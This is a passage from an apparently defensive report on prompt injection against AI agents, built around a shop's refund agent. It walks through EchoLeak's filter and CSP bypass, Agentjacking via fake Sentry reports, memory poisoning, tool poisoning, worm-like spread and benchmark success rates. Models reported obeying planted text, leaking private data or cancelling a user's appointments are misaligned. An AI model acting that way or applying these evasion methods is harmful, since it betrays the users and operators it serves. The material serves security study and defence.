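Each role can narrow the set of responses allowed by the roles above it, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no allowed response. Suppose the shop forbids late refunds, and a customer asks for one and wants the answer in French. If the model applied this formula literally, it would ignore her whole message, because no response can satisfy both her and the shop, whereas a sensible agent would refuse the refund in French.

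The formula also takes the roles as given. As Edelman and colleagues note, role spoofing exploits the ranking instead of overriding it. A model that reliably puts users above tools will also obey a tool result it mistakes for a user's message.

Developers have adopted the idea in their published rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites the system card for GPT-5, which sets out a chain of command among sources of instructions. Models vary widely in how well they follow such rules. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, but the user's task over a tool result in only 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the tool conflicts and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

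Good results against users don't guarantee good results against tools. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tools. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised its score on tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, but had no effect on Qwen 3 235B. Operators can easily test such a warning on their own models.

Some gaps in models' defences come from their training examples. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked examples in which two sources give the model competing goals, rather than one source restricting how it pursues the other's goal. Adding examples with competing goals improved two models on tasks they had not seen in training.

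### A tendency, but a costly one to overcome

The main objection to the hierarchy is that training makes a model likely to follow it but can't guarantee that it will, and security requires a guarantee. Defenders can reply that making attacks harder is still useful, and Guo and colleagues provide evidence that training does this. They trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept revising its attacks, then paid 127 people to attack the model as it was before and after this training. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after, even though their attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

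If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 emails would give an attacker a 53% chance of at least one success against the original model and 18% against the trained one. With 500 emails, the chance against the trained model would rise to 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures, but the calculation shows how persistence reduces the benefit of training. Each failed attempt also gives the shop a chance to notice the attack and block the sender.

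Automation makes attempts cheaper. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, its success rate climbed as training went on.

### An email from the manager

An attacker emails the shop's agent from a domain he registered, using the manager's name as his display name. He writes that a customer is furious about a cracked kettle and tells the agent to refund 400 dollars to a new account at once, without the usual approval.

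The email passes the mail server's check because it came from the domain in its address. The check could have caught an email forged to look as if it came from the shop's own domain, but it would also pass one from someone who had broken into the manager's real mailbox.

The application also has the sender's full address, which it can compare with the staff list, and a record that the message came through the public inbox. A carelessly built application discards this information and copies only the display name and the text into the context window as an ordinary user message. A better one delivers the email as a tool result, encodes any typed markers as plain text, labels the sender as unverified, and withholds the refund tool.

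The careless application gives the model a user message signed by the manager, and nothing contradicts it. Better training on the hierarchy wouldn't correct the "user" label. The better application passes the text as a tool result that sounds like a manager, and the model's training makes it less likely to obey. Even if the refund tool had remained available and the model had called it, the refund function would have sent the 400-dollar payment to staff for approval.

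The shop can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every request in an email, because customers legitimately ask for refunds that way. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that whether a message serves as an instruction or as data in a task depends on the context. The agent should be able to treat an email as a customer's request and look up the order without accepting the sender's claim to be exempt from the rules.

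The standard labels also have no rank for managers. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing hierarchies for tying authority to a few roles fixed in training, while organisations have many more levels of trust. The shop can avoid relying on the model to recognise its manager by having her sign in to a staff console to approve exceptional refunds. The agent can then treat emails in her name, even genuine ones, like those from anyone else.

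## How can content that an agent reads redirect its tools?

Unlike the email in the manager's name, many indirect injections make no claim about who wrote them. The attacker leaves ordinary-looking text where an agent will find it, and the damage depends on what the agent can do after reading it.

### From a planted sentence to a sent email

A stranger emails the shop about a late parcel. Halfway down the email, he asks whoever handles the complaint to reply with the delivery addresses of other customers whose parcels were late, so that he can compare routes. Nothing happens for two weeks, until a clerk asks the agent to summarise the month's delivery complaints.

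| Stage | What happens | Component that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The email reaches the inbox | The mail filter, if it recognises the text as an attack |
| Retrieval | The agent's search returns the email because it resembles the clerk's request | The search component, if it leaves out mail from strangers |
| Interpretation | The model treats the stranger's request as part of its task | The model, through its training and the labels around the text |
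| Tool call | The model outputs a call to the email tool, with the addresses in the message | The software that carries out tool calls, if it withholds the email tool during a summary |
| Effect | The mail server sends the addresses to the stranger | The mail server, if it holds customer records addressed to a new recipient |

The clerk did nothing unusual. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything.

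In the first three stages, the defence mostly depends on judging the purpose of a text, which the attacker can reword until it passes. Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection, as can images, audio and video if the model accepts them. From the tool call onwards, the attack consists of a tool name, a recipient and a list of addresses, which ordinary code can check.

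Some of these controls work only for certain tasks. Excluding emails from strangers would have protected the clerk's summary, but an agent that answers complaints has to read them.

### What the attacker wants from the tools

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich ranks the attacker's possible goals by severity. The most serious is tool hijack, in which the attacker chooses both the tool the model calls and the content it sends to that tool. The stranger achieved this when the agent sent an email the clerk had not asked for.

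In parameter manipulation, the model calls the right tool, but the attacker controls one of its arguments. For example, a stranger might send an email that quotes the order number for a cracked kettle and gives new bank details. When a clerk later asks the agent to refund that order, the agent sends the right amount for the right order to the stranger's account. Withholding unexpected tools wouldn't help, because the clerk did ask for a refund. The refund function would have to ignore the account that the agent supplies and refund the card that the customer used.

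The third outcome is contamination, where injected text ends up in a legitimate call that the attacker wasn't targeting. For example, the agent logs the late-parcel complaint and copies the stranger's sentence into the order notes. Russinovich tracks contamination but doesn't count it as a compromise, which is reasonable when measuring a single attack. The shop should take it more seriously, because the sentence is now in the company's own records and the next agent to read them may have fewer restrictions than one that reads the public inbox.

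### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but it can read emails that outsiders send them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak data from its context window. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Itay Ravia, who now heads the team, presents its findings in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

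The email first had to pass a classifier Microsoft had trained to detect injections. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Many genuine emails ask a colleague to compile information, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one might also have blocked ordinary mail.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems represent each piece of text as a point in a mathematical space and return the pieces closest to the user's question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions will bring it up. The researchers wrote a long email that such a system would split into pieces. Each piece began with the heading of a guide to a different staff matter, such as leave or induction, followed by the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". His team didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests,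 questions on various topics brought up the email.

The model then followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address, which made Copilot a confused deputy. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it.

Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen. When someone opens a link, the server that receives the request can record the whole address, including any data in it. Copilot therefore removed external links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing them in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. The filter missed another Markdown form, which puts the address elsewhere in the text, much like a footnote. At this point the attack worked if the employee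 clicked the link.

The attacker could avoid the need for a click by using an image, because browsers load images automatically and the filter also missed footnote-style images. But Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request. Several Microsoft services were on it, and the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did so without one. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

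In the email, the attacker also asked the recipient not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link.

Ravia knows of no administrator setting that a company could have used to prevent the attack. This version of the attack would have failed if Copilot's link filter had caught every link, or if the Teams service had refused to fetch addresses supplied by strangers. Reddy and Gujral recommend acting earlier, by keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the context window. For example, they suggest putting tags around external text and instructing the model not to obey it, but this still relies on the model to follow that instruction. A stricter separation would leave outside emails out of the context window altogether, but Copilot could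 then no longer answer questions that need both an outside email and an internal file.

### Microsoft's response

Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from external content, and the patches reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers.

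INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's score as 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumption that the harm stays within the vulnerable component, which is hard to reconcile with a leak that passed through an inbox, Copilot, a browser and Teams.

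Reddy and Gujral say that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison (2025) disagrees and describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what an attacker could steal, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

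In July 2025 Microsoft published its approach, which is to design applications so that an injection can succeed without causing harm. Its guidance for developers advises assuming that indirect injection is inevitable. One measure is to block known leak channels with fixed rules, and Microsoft says that it also looks for variants when somebody reports a channel. This matters because a fixed rule is dependable only for the cases it covers. EchoLeak's links got past a filter because Markdown had more ways to write a link than the filter's developers had allowed for.

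### Agentjacking: a fake bug report

Outsiders can reach an agent through email and, less obviously, through error logs, which people think of as written by their own software.

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A site's public code contains an identifier called a DSN, which visitors' browsers use to send these reports. The DSN lets its holder submit reports but not read them, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described how an attacker could use a DSN to reach a programmer's computer, a technique Tenet named agentjacking.

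The attacker copies the DSN from the site's code and submits a false error report with a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. Later, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The agent receives the false advice in a tool-role message from a service the programmer chose. The advice recommends running a package that the attacker has published, and the agent runs it with the programmer's privileges. Such a package could collect passwords and keys for the company's cloud services and source code.

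Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran Tenet's harmless test package. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable DSN, an address to which outsiders can send content. An organisation is at risk only if its programmers connect an agent to Sentry and let it run commands.

The reported 85% success rate is also uncertain because sources disagree about which agents it covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies it to the most popular coding agents as a group, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone.

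Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to Hackread, Sentry added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker can avoid by using different wording. Tenet thinks a broader fix would be difficult for Sentry because the fault lies in how agents treat tool results. Sentry's MCP server could still help by separating strangers' text from Sentry's own, so that a false "resolution" would at least be labelled as a stranger's.

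Instructing the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack in Tenet's tests. Tenet, which sells protection for running agents, concludes that only monitoring agents as they run can catch it. But the harm also depends on whether the agent can run a new package on a machine that holds valuable keys. A company could limit the harm, even if nobody recognises the false report, by requiring approval for new packages or running the agent in an isolated environment without the keys.

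### Poisoned, altered and look-alike tools

Sentry's legitimate tool returned text written by a stranger. A tool's supplier can also be the attacker, and can then control more than the tool's results. By comparison, the attacker Russinovich describes cannot change the tools' descriptions or the arguments they accept.

In tool poisoning, the supplier hides instructions in a tool's description. The parcel tracking tool's description might tell the model to look up the customer's full record before each call and include it in a field called "reference". The application loads this text in every session, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a search to retrieve it. The instructions can also affect other suppliers' tools, since the model reads all the descriptions together. The shop would see what looks like an ordinary lookup in its own database, followed by a call to the courier.

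The first defense is for a person to read the tool's whole description before the shop connects it, because a summary on an approval screen may leave out the relevant sentence. The software that runs the tool calls can then restrict their arguments. For example, if "reference" accepts only a parcel number in the courier's format, the software will reject a customer's record.

A supplier can also pass the review with an honest description and change it afterwards. MCP clients get tool descriptions from the server, so the text the model reads in June may differ from the text staff approved in March. The application can save a hash of the approved description, which is a short value computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the hash no longer matches, the application disables the tool until somebody has reviewed it. This check doesn't detect changes to the supplier's code, so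 a remote tool can start copying the data it receives while keeping the same description. The shop should therefore send the tool only the data it needs.

Look-alike tools exploit how a model chooses which tool to call. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) rightly describes the protocol's consistent format for passing context to models as a benefit, but it also means that a bank's refund tool and a stranger's imitation reach the model in the same form. If the imitation has a similar name and is described as the newer version, the model may choose it. The attacker then receives the order number, the amount and anything else in the call, and can return a false confirmation.

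The application has a record of which server offered each tool, even if the model calls the wrong one. The shop can configure its software to allow refund calls only to the bank's server and to reject a new tool whose name resembles an existing one. Staff also need to check that they are connecting to the bank's real server, because a fixed list of allowed servers offers no protection if the imitation is on it.

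### A hostile agent on the other side

Some attacks contain nothing that looks like an injected instruction. Suppose the shop's agent is arranging for a courier to collect a cracked kettle from a customer. The courier's agent asks for her address and then for her usual hours at home, which are both relevant to a collection. It then asks how often she orders, supposedly to choose a suitable van.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark for conversations in which a personal assistant negotiates on a user's behalf with an outside agent that may be malicious. The assistant has access to the user's emails, calendar, medical history and financial records. The outside agent sells travel, property services or insurance, and can attack only through what it writes in the conversation. The benchmark has twelve user profiles, four for each subject, and 864 attacks.

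Of these, 611 try to obtain private information. The researchers divide the information into three groups of roughly equal size. Some has nothing to do with the task, such as an employer's name when planning a holiday. Some is related but unnecessary, such as the dates of past trips. The rest is useful only in less detail. For example, a home buyer's assistant may say that the buyer needs room for guests, but not that her parents visit every month from Vancouver.

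The other 253 attacks are meant to make the assistant act against its user's wishes. In one, the user has asked for help fitting house viewings around her appointments. The outside agent suggests reducing her stress by cancelling a fertility consultation and a marriage counselling session, and the assistant has a calendar tool that can cancel them.

Across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and the security attacks in 2% to 60%. More capable models completed more of their tasks but also leaked more. Gomaa and colleagues attribute this to models' inability to tell legitimate cooperation from manipulation. A model that is better at planning a trip presumably also uses more of the user's records, so it has more to reveal.

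The percentages cover harms of very different severity. A privacy attack can succeed because the assistant gave an exact detail where a general one would have been enough. Attempts at upselling make up 61% of the security attacks, so many of the breaches are expensive choices rather than cancelled appointments. The researchers generated the profiles and attacks with Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models they tested, and then checked them by hand. Newer models may behave differently.

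Gomaa and colleagues argue that filtering data beforehand is not enough, because useful and private details often occur in the same email. Filtering is therefore difficult for a personal assistant, but it is easier for the shop, whose order database has separate fields. While the shop's agent talks to the courier, the application can give the agent only the address and the parcel's size. The problem returns if the agent also has the customer's complaint in its context window.

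### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak exploited all three. Copilot could read internal files, an outsider could email it, and the browser could send data out by loading an image. Removing any one of these capabilities would have stopped the theft.

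The outward channel is the easiest to overlook. Copilot could send data to strangers by displaying an image, although Microsoft had given it no tool for that purpose. A refund tool can also send data out if it lets the agent write a reference that appears on the recipient's bank statement.

Whether an agent calls a tool can itself reveal information. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who can observe whether a call took place and so learns one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A four-digit door code in a delivery note has 10,000 possible values. Since $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, fourteen such answers would reveal it. An agent that runs every few minutes could leak the code in an afternoon.

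Willison's conditions concern data theft. An operator who treats them as a general safety test will miss other harms, as the shop's agent shows.

| Harm | Needs private data? | Needs untrusted content? | Needs an outward channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives customers' addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent refunds a stranger | No | Yes | No |
| The agent deletes or changes orders | No | Yes | No |
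| Customers receive a fraudulent link in the shop's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk receives a false answer | No | Yes | No |

An attacker can obtain a false refund with only an email that the agent reads and the agent's refund tool. He can supply an order number from his own purchase, so the agent doesn't need to find a secret, and the refund pays him without the agent sending him a message. Deletion requires even less, because the attacker's only gain is the damage.

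To send fraudulent links through an agent, an attacker needs it to have a messaging tool but needs no private data except a recipient's address, which the attacker may already know. Microsoft notes that these messages pass the usual checks for forged email because they come from the user's account.

Tenet later researched agents that manage a company's network settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how an attacker could use these agents to reroute a company's email and web traffic around its firewall. The attacker may then be able to read the rerouted traffic, although changing a setting doesn't by itself expose any data.

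Untrusted content is the only condition that appears in every row, and the one a customer service agent can least do without. To guard against theft, the shop can cut off the data or the channel. For the other harms, it has to limit the actions themselves by checking refunds and keeping deleted orders recoverable.

An agent can also meet all three of Willison's conditions across separate sessions. It might read a stranger's email on Monday with no access to customer records, then handle those records on Tuesday with no untrusted text in view. Each session passes Willison's test on its own, but together they meet all three conditions if the agent saved a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday.

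### Instructions that stay in memory

ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive, and its memory is on by default. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes how an attacker could exploit the two features together. Radware had already found a simpler flaw, which it called ShadowLeak. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's research feature followed instructions written in tiny or white-on-white text in an email when it read the inbox. Radware reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August.

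ZombieAgent also began with an email containing hidden instructions, which took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. According to Radware (2026), the data then left from OpenAI's servers. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the request, so a browser policy or a company firewall had a chance to block it. A request from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's never crosses the company's network.

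The new element was persistence. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware's researchers implanted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. This technique, called memory poisoning, changes how an operator has to respond. If the shop's agent has saved a note that refunds for a certain customer go to a new account, deleting the original email won't remove the note. A clerk who later investigates a misdirected refund may find no hostile text in the conversation.

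The software that writes to the memory could stop this by refusing to save anything while the agent is reading a stranger's email. If that is too strict, it could record the source of each note, so that the shop can find and delete every note that came from a malicious message. It should also keep important facts, such as bank details, out of the notes and have the agent look them up in the database.

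Companies are already trying to manipulate assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened an assistant with a hidden instruction, for instance to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't measure how many of these attempts changed an assistant's later advice. The user also has to click the button, as with the link that built an agent in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. Because the companies used the technique on real customers, this is stronger evidence of everyday use than a researcher's demonstration.

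TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. Radware announced it publicly on 8 January. Patching the vulnerability doesn't necessarily remove what an attacker has already saved in the agent's memory, so anyone who suspects an earlier attack should also check the stored memories.

### Instructions that spread

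An agent that can send messages may pass on the attacker's instructions. Radware warned that ZombieAgent could spread like a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a single malicious email could start the attack, which could then reach the victim's contacts inside and outside the organisation. Those contacts would see a message from somebody they know.

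Whether such an attack grows depends on two numbers. Let $k$ be the number of contacts that each compromised agent writes to, and $p$ the share of those contacts whose own agent reads the message and obeys it. Each compromised agent then produces on average

$$R = k \times p$$

new ones. With 40 messages and a 5% success rate, $R$ is 2, and the tenth round alone would add about 1,000 compromised agents ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). If $R$ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the attack dies out.

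The figures are invented. Real contacts also overlap, so growth would slow as the attack ran out of new people. A mail server could limit the spread further. If it let an agent send ten messages to people who hadn't written first and held the rest until a person had checked them, $k$ would fall from 40 to 10 and $R$ from 2 to 0.5. The shop's agent normally replies to customers one at a time, so this limit would rarely affect it.

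## How often do these attacks succeed?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's stated goal. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, and results for a single model can span almost that whole range, as GPT-5's did in MCP Security Bench. The rate depends on the task, what the attacker knows, how many tries they get, whether they adapt to the defence, and what the researchers count as success.

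### One try and a hundred tries

Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of getting a false refund from the shop's agent. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ emails works is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, an attacker who makes $k = 100$ attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, so a defence that lets through only 1% of attempts may still be useless.

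Repeated attempts at an attack are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

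The gap arises partly because some tasks are harder to attack than others. An email that always worked on one of the shop's hundred kinds of task and never on the rest would have an average success rate of 1%, but sending it a hundred times against the same randomly chosen task would still give only a 1% chance of success. If the chance of success varies between tasks and the attacker doesn't adapt after failing, the formula overstates what repetition achieves. An attacker who rewrites each message after a refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

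Success rates also depend on whether researchers count attempts or targets. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment, and reported that 1.4% of all attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. If the attacker used all 100 attempts, an average of 1.4 attacks succeeded per environment, although the successes may have fallen in only a few environments. The chance of a break-in after 100 attempts is probably much higher than 1.4%.

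### AgentDojo, the common test bed

Many of the published success rates for attacks on agents with tools come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office and bank in which an agent works for a user while an attacker plants text in what the agent reads. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for 629 test cases in total.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
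|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account instead. The simulation has marked places, such as the body of an email, where the attacker's text can go. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

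AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low attack success rate doesn't show that an agent is useful, so it should be read with the other two numbers. An agent that does nothing would have a rate of zero. In 2024, more capable models were often easier to attack, a pattern Zhang and colleagues later reported too.

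The early scores are now out of date. Even without an attack, every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. The most effective single wording, a note presenting the attacker's task as something to do first, succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the Slack setting but zero for one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal information.

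Debenedetti and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised the attack success rate by only 1.9 percentage points over a version without names. Getting either name wrong cut the rate from 45.8% to around 23%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case added about ten percentage points, which is roughly what an attacker gains from being able to try again.

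Researchers still use and extend AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, while *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the original four settings to examine whether the security rankings of 13 models change with the point of attack. Two AgentDojo scores may therefore come from different sets of cases, so readers comparing them should check the version as well as the model.

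### Personal data that the agent has seen

In AgentDojo's original data-theft cases, the attacker targeted information in content he could already influence, such as a security code in an email. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether he could also get information the agent had seen earlier in its work.

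The researchers used the 16 banking tasks and four injections, each asking the agent to email the user's details to an outsider. One asked for a password alone, two for a password with other details, and one for other details only. The attacker could plant text in the agent's data but could not change the system prompt. They assumed that the attacker also knew how the retrieval system worked, which an outsider usually would not.

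Across six models, most attack success rates averaged around 20%, with Llama 4 highest at 40%. Success depended heavily on the type of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the attacker avoided mentioning a password, but every model except Llama 4 refused every time when the attacker asked only for the password.

Asking for a password along with one other detail raised the success rate, but mostly because the researchers counted a leak of either item as a success. When they counted only passwords, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked them in three of 16 tasks (18.75%), Llama 4 in two (12.5%) and the other four models in none. More of the models leaked passwords when the request included two other details.

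Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the caution about passwords. If so, that training would do little to protect the shop's customer addresses and order histories, which look like ordinary working data.

The measured effectiveness of defences also depended on the choice of tasks. On the original 16 tasks, filtering out detected injections and repeating the user's request after each tool call each cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o to zero. After the researchers added 32 synthetic banking tasks, the average rate without added defences was about 15%, no defence cut it to zero, and repeating the request was much less effective. Tasks that retrieved account information or changed security settings were more vulnerable than payments, perhaps because a request to look up and send data resembles the attack.

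### The Attacker Moves Second

The attackers in those tests mostly used prepared wordings, but real attackers can study a defence and write an attack to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of tokens, which requires full access to the model. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks. The third repeatedly altered its most promising attacks and kept the best. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they expected to work best and gave it plenty of computing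 power.

| Defence | Type | Meant to stop | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% |
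| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Mainly injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were close to zero. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The defences were just as strong when Nasr and colleagues attacked them, but the earlier tests had used attacks that the defences already handled.

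Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. An attacker who knew nothing about this still succeeded in 76% of cases. The rate rose to 95% for an attacker who knew the design and wrote instructions that applied only outside a summarising task.

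On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors as a group succeeded in all of them, despite having limited information about the target. However, 500 people trying one case pose a different threat from a single dishonest customer.

These rates don't predict how many hostile emails would get past a given filter. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, and they did not limit the resources used to do it. Their automated attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which the shop would have no reason to show a stranger. They accept that filters can stop careless or opportunistic attackers. The rates also can't be compared across defences, because the researchers tested each defence roughly as its developers had. The study does undermine any claim of security based only on tests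 against a fixed list of old attacks.

### Figures from developers in 2026

AI companies publish safety tests of new models in system cards. Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injections succeed, by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the card released in February 2026, where Anthropic lists these tests under adaptive attackers. The figures for Opus 5, released in July, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

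| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's mixed test | 1 and 15 | 0.5% and 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's mixed test | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% |
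| Opus 5 | Web browsing in Anthropic's software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attackers succeeded against it in another, so the model's security depends on the setting. The shop's agent, which reads emails and calls a refund tool, operates in a different setting from both.

According to TechFeed, the mixed test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a screen, and draws on 1,130 attacks that work across a range of situations. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same test, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair sign of improvement. Opus 5's 2.0% isn't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the number of attempts was different and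 the attacks probably were too.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent tasks were in resisting prompt injection. This is good news for operators, but resistance to attacks that work on many models may not extend to attacks that someone has spent a month tailoring to Opus 5.

The 0% success rate for web browsing also has a margin of error. If the true rate were 2.3% and the 129 scenarios were single, independent trials, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes, since $0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$. And attackers look for the page or wording that the testers left out, rather than picking scenarios at random. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

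### What criminals are selling

Laboratory rates describe what happens once somebody attacks. How often anyone does is a separate question with much poorer evidence.

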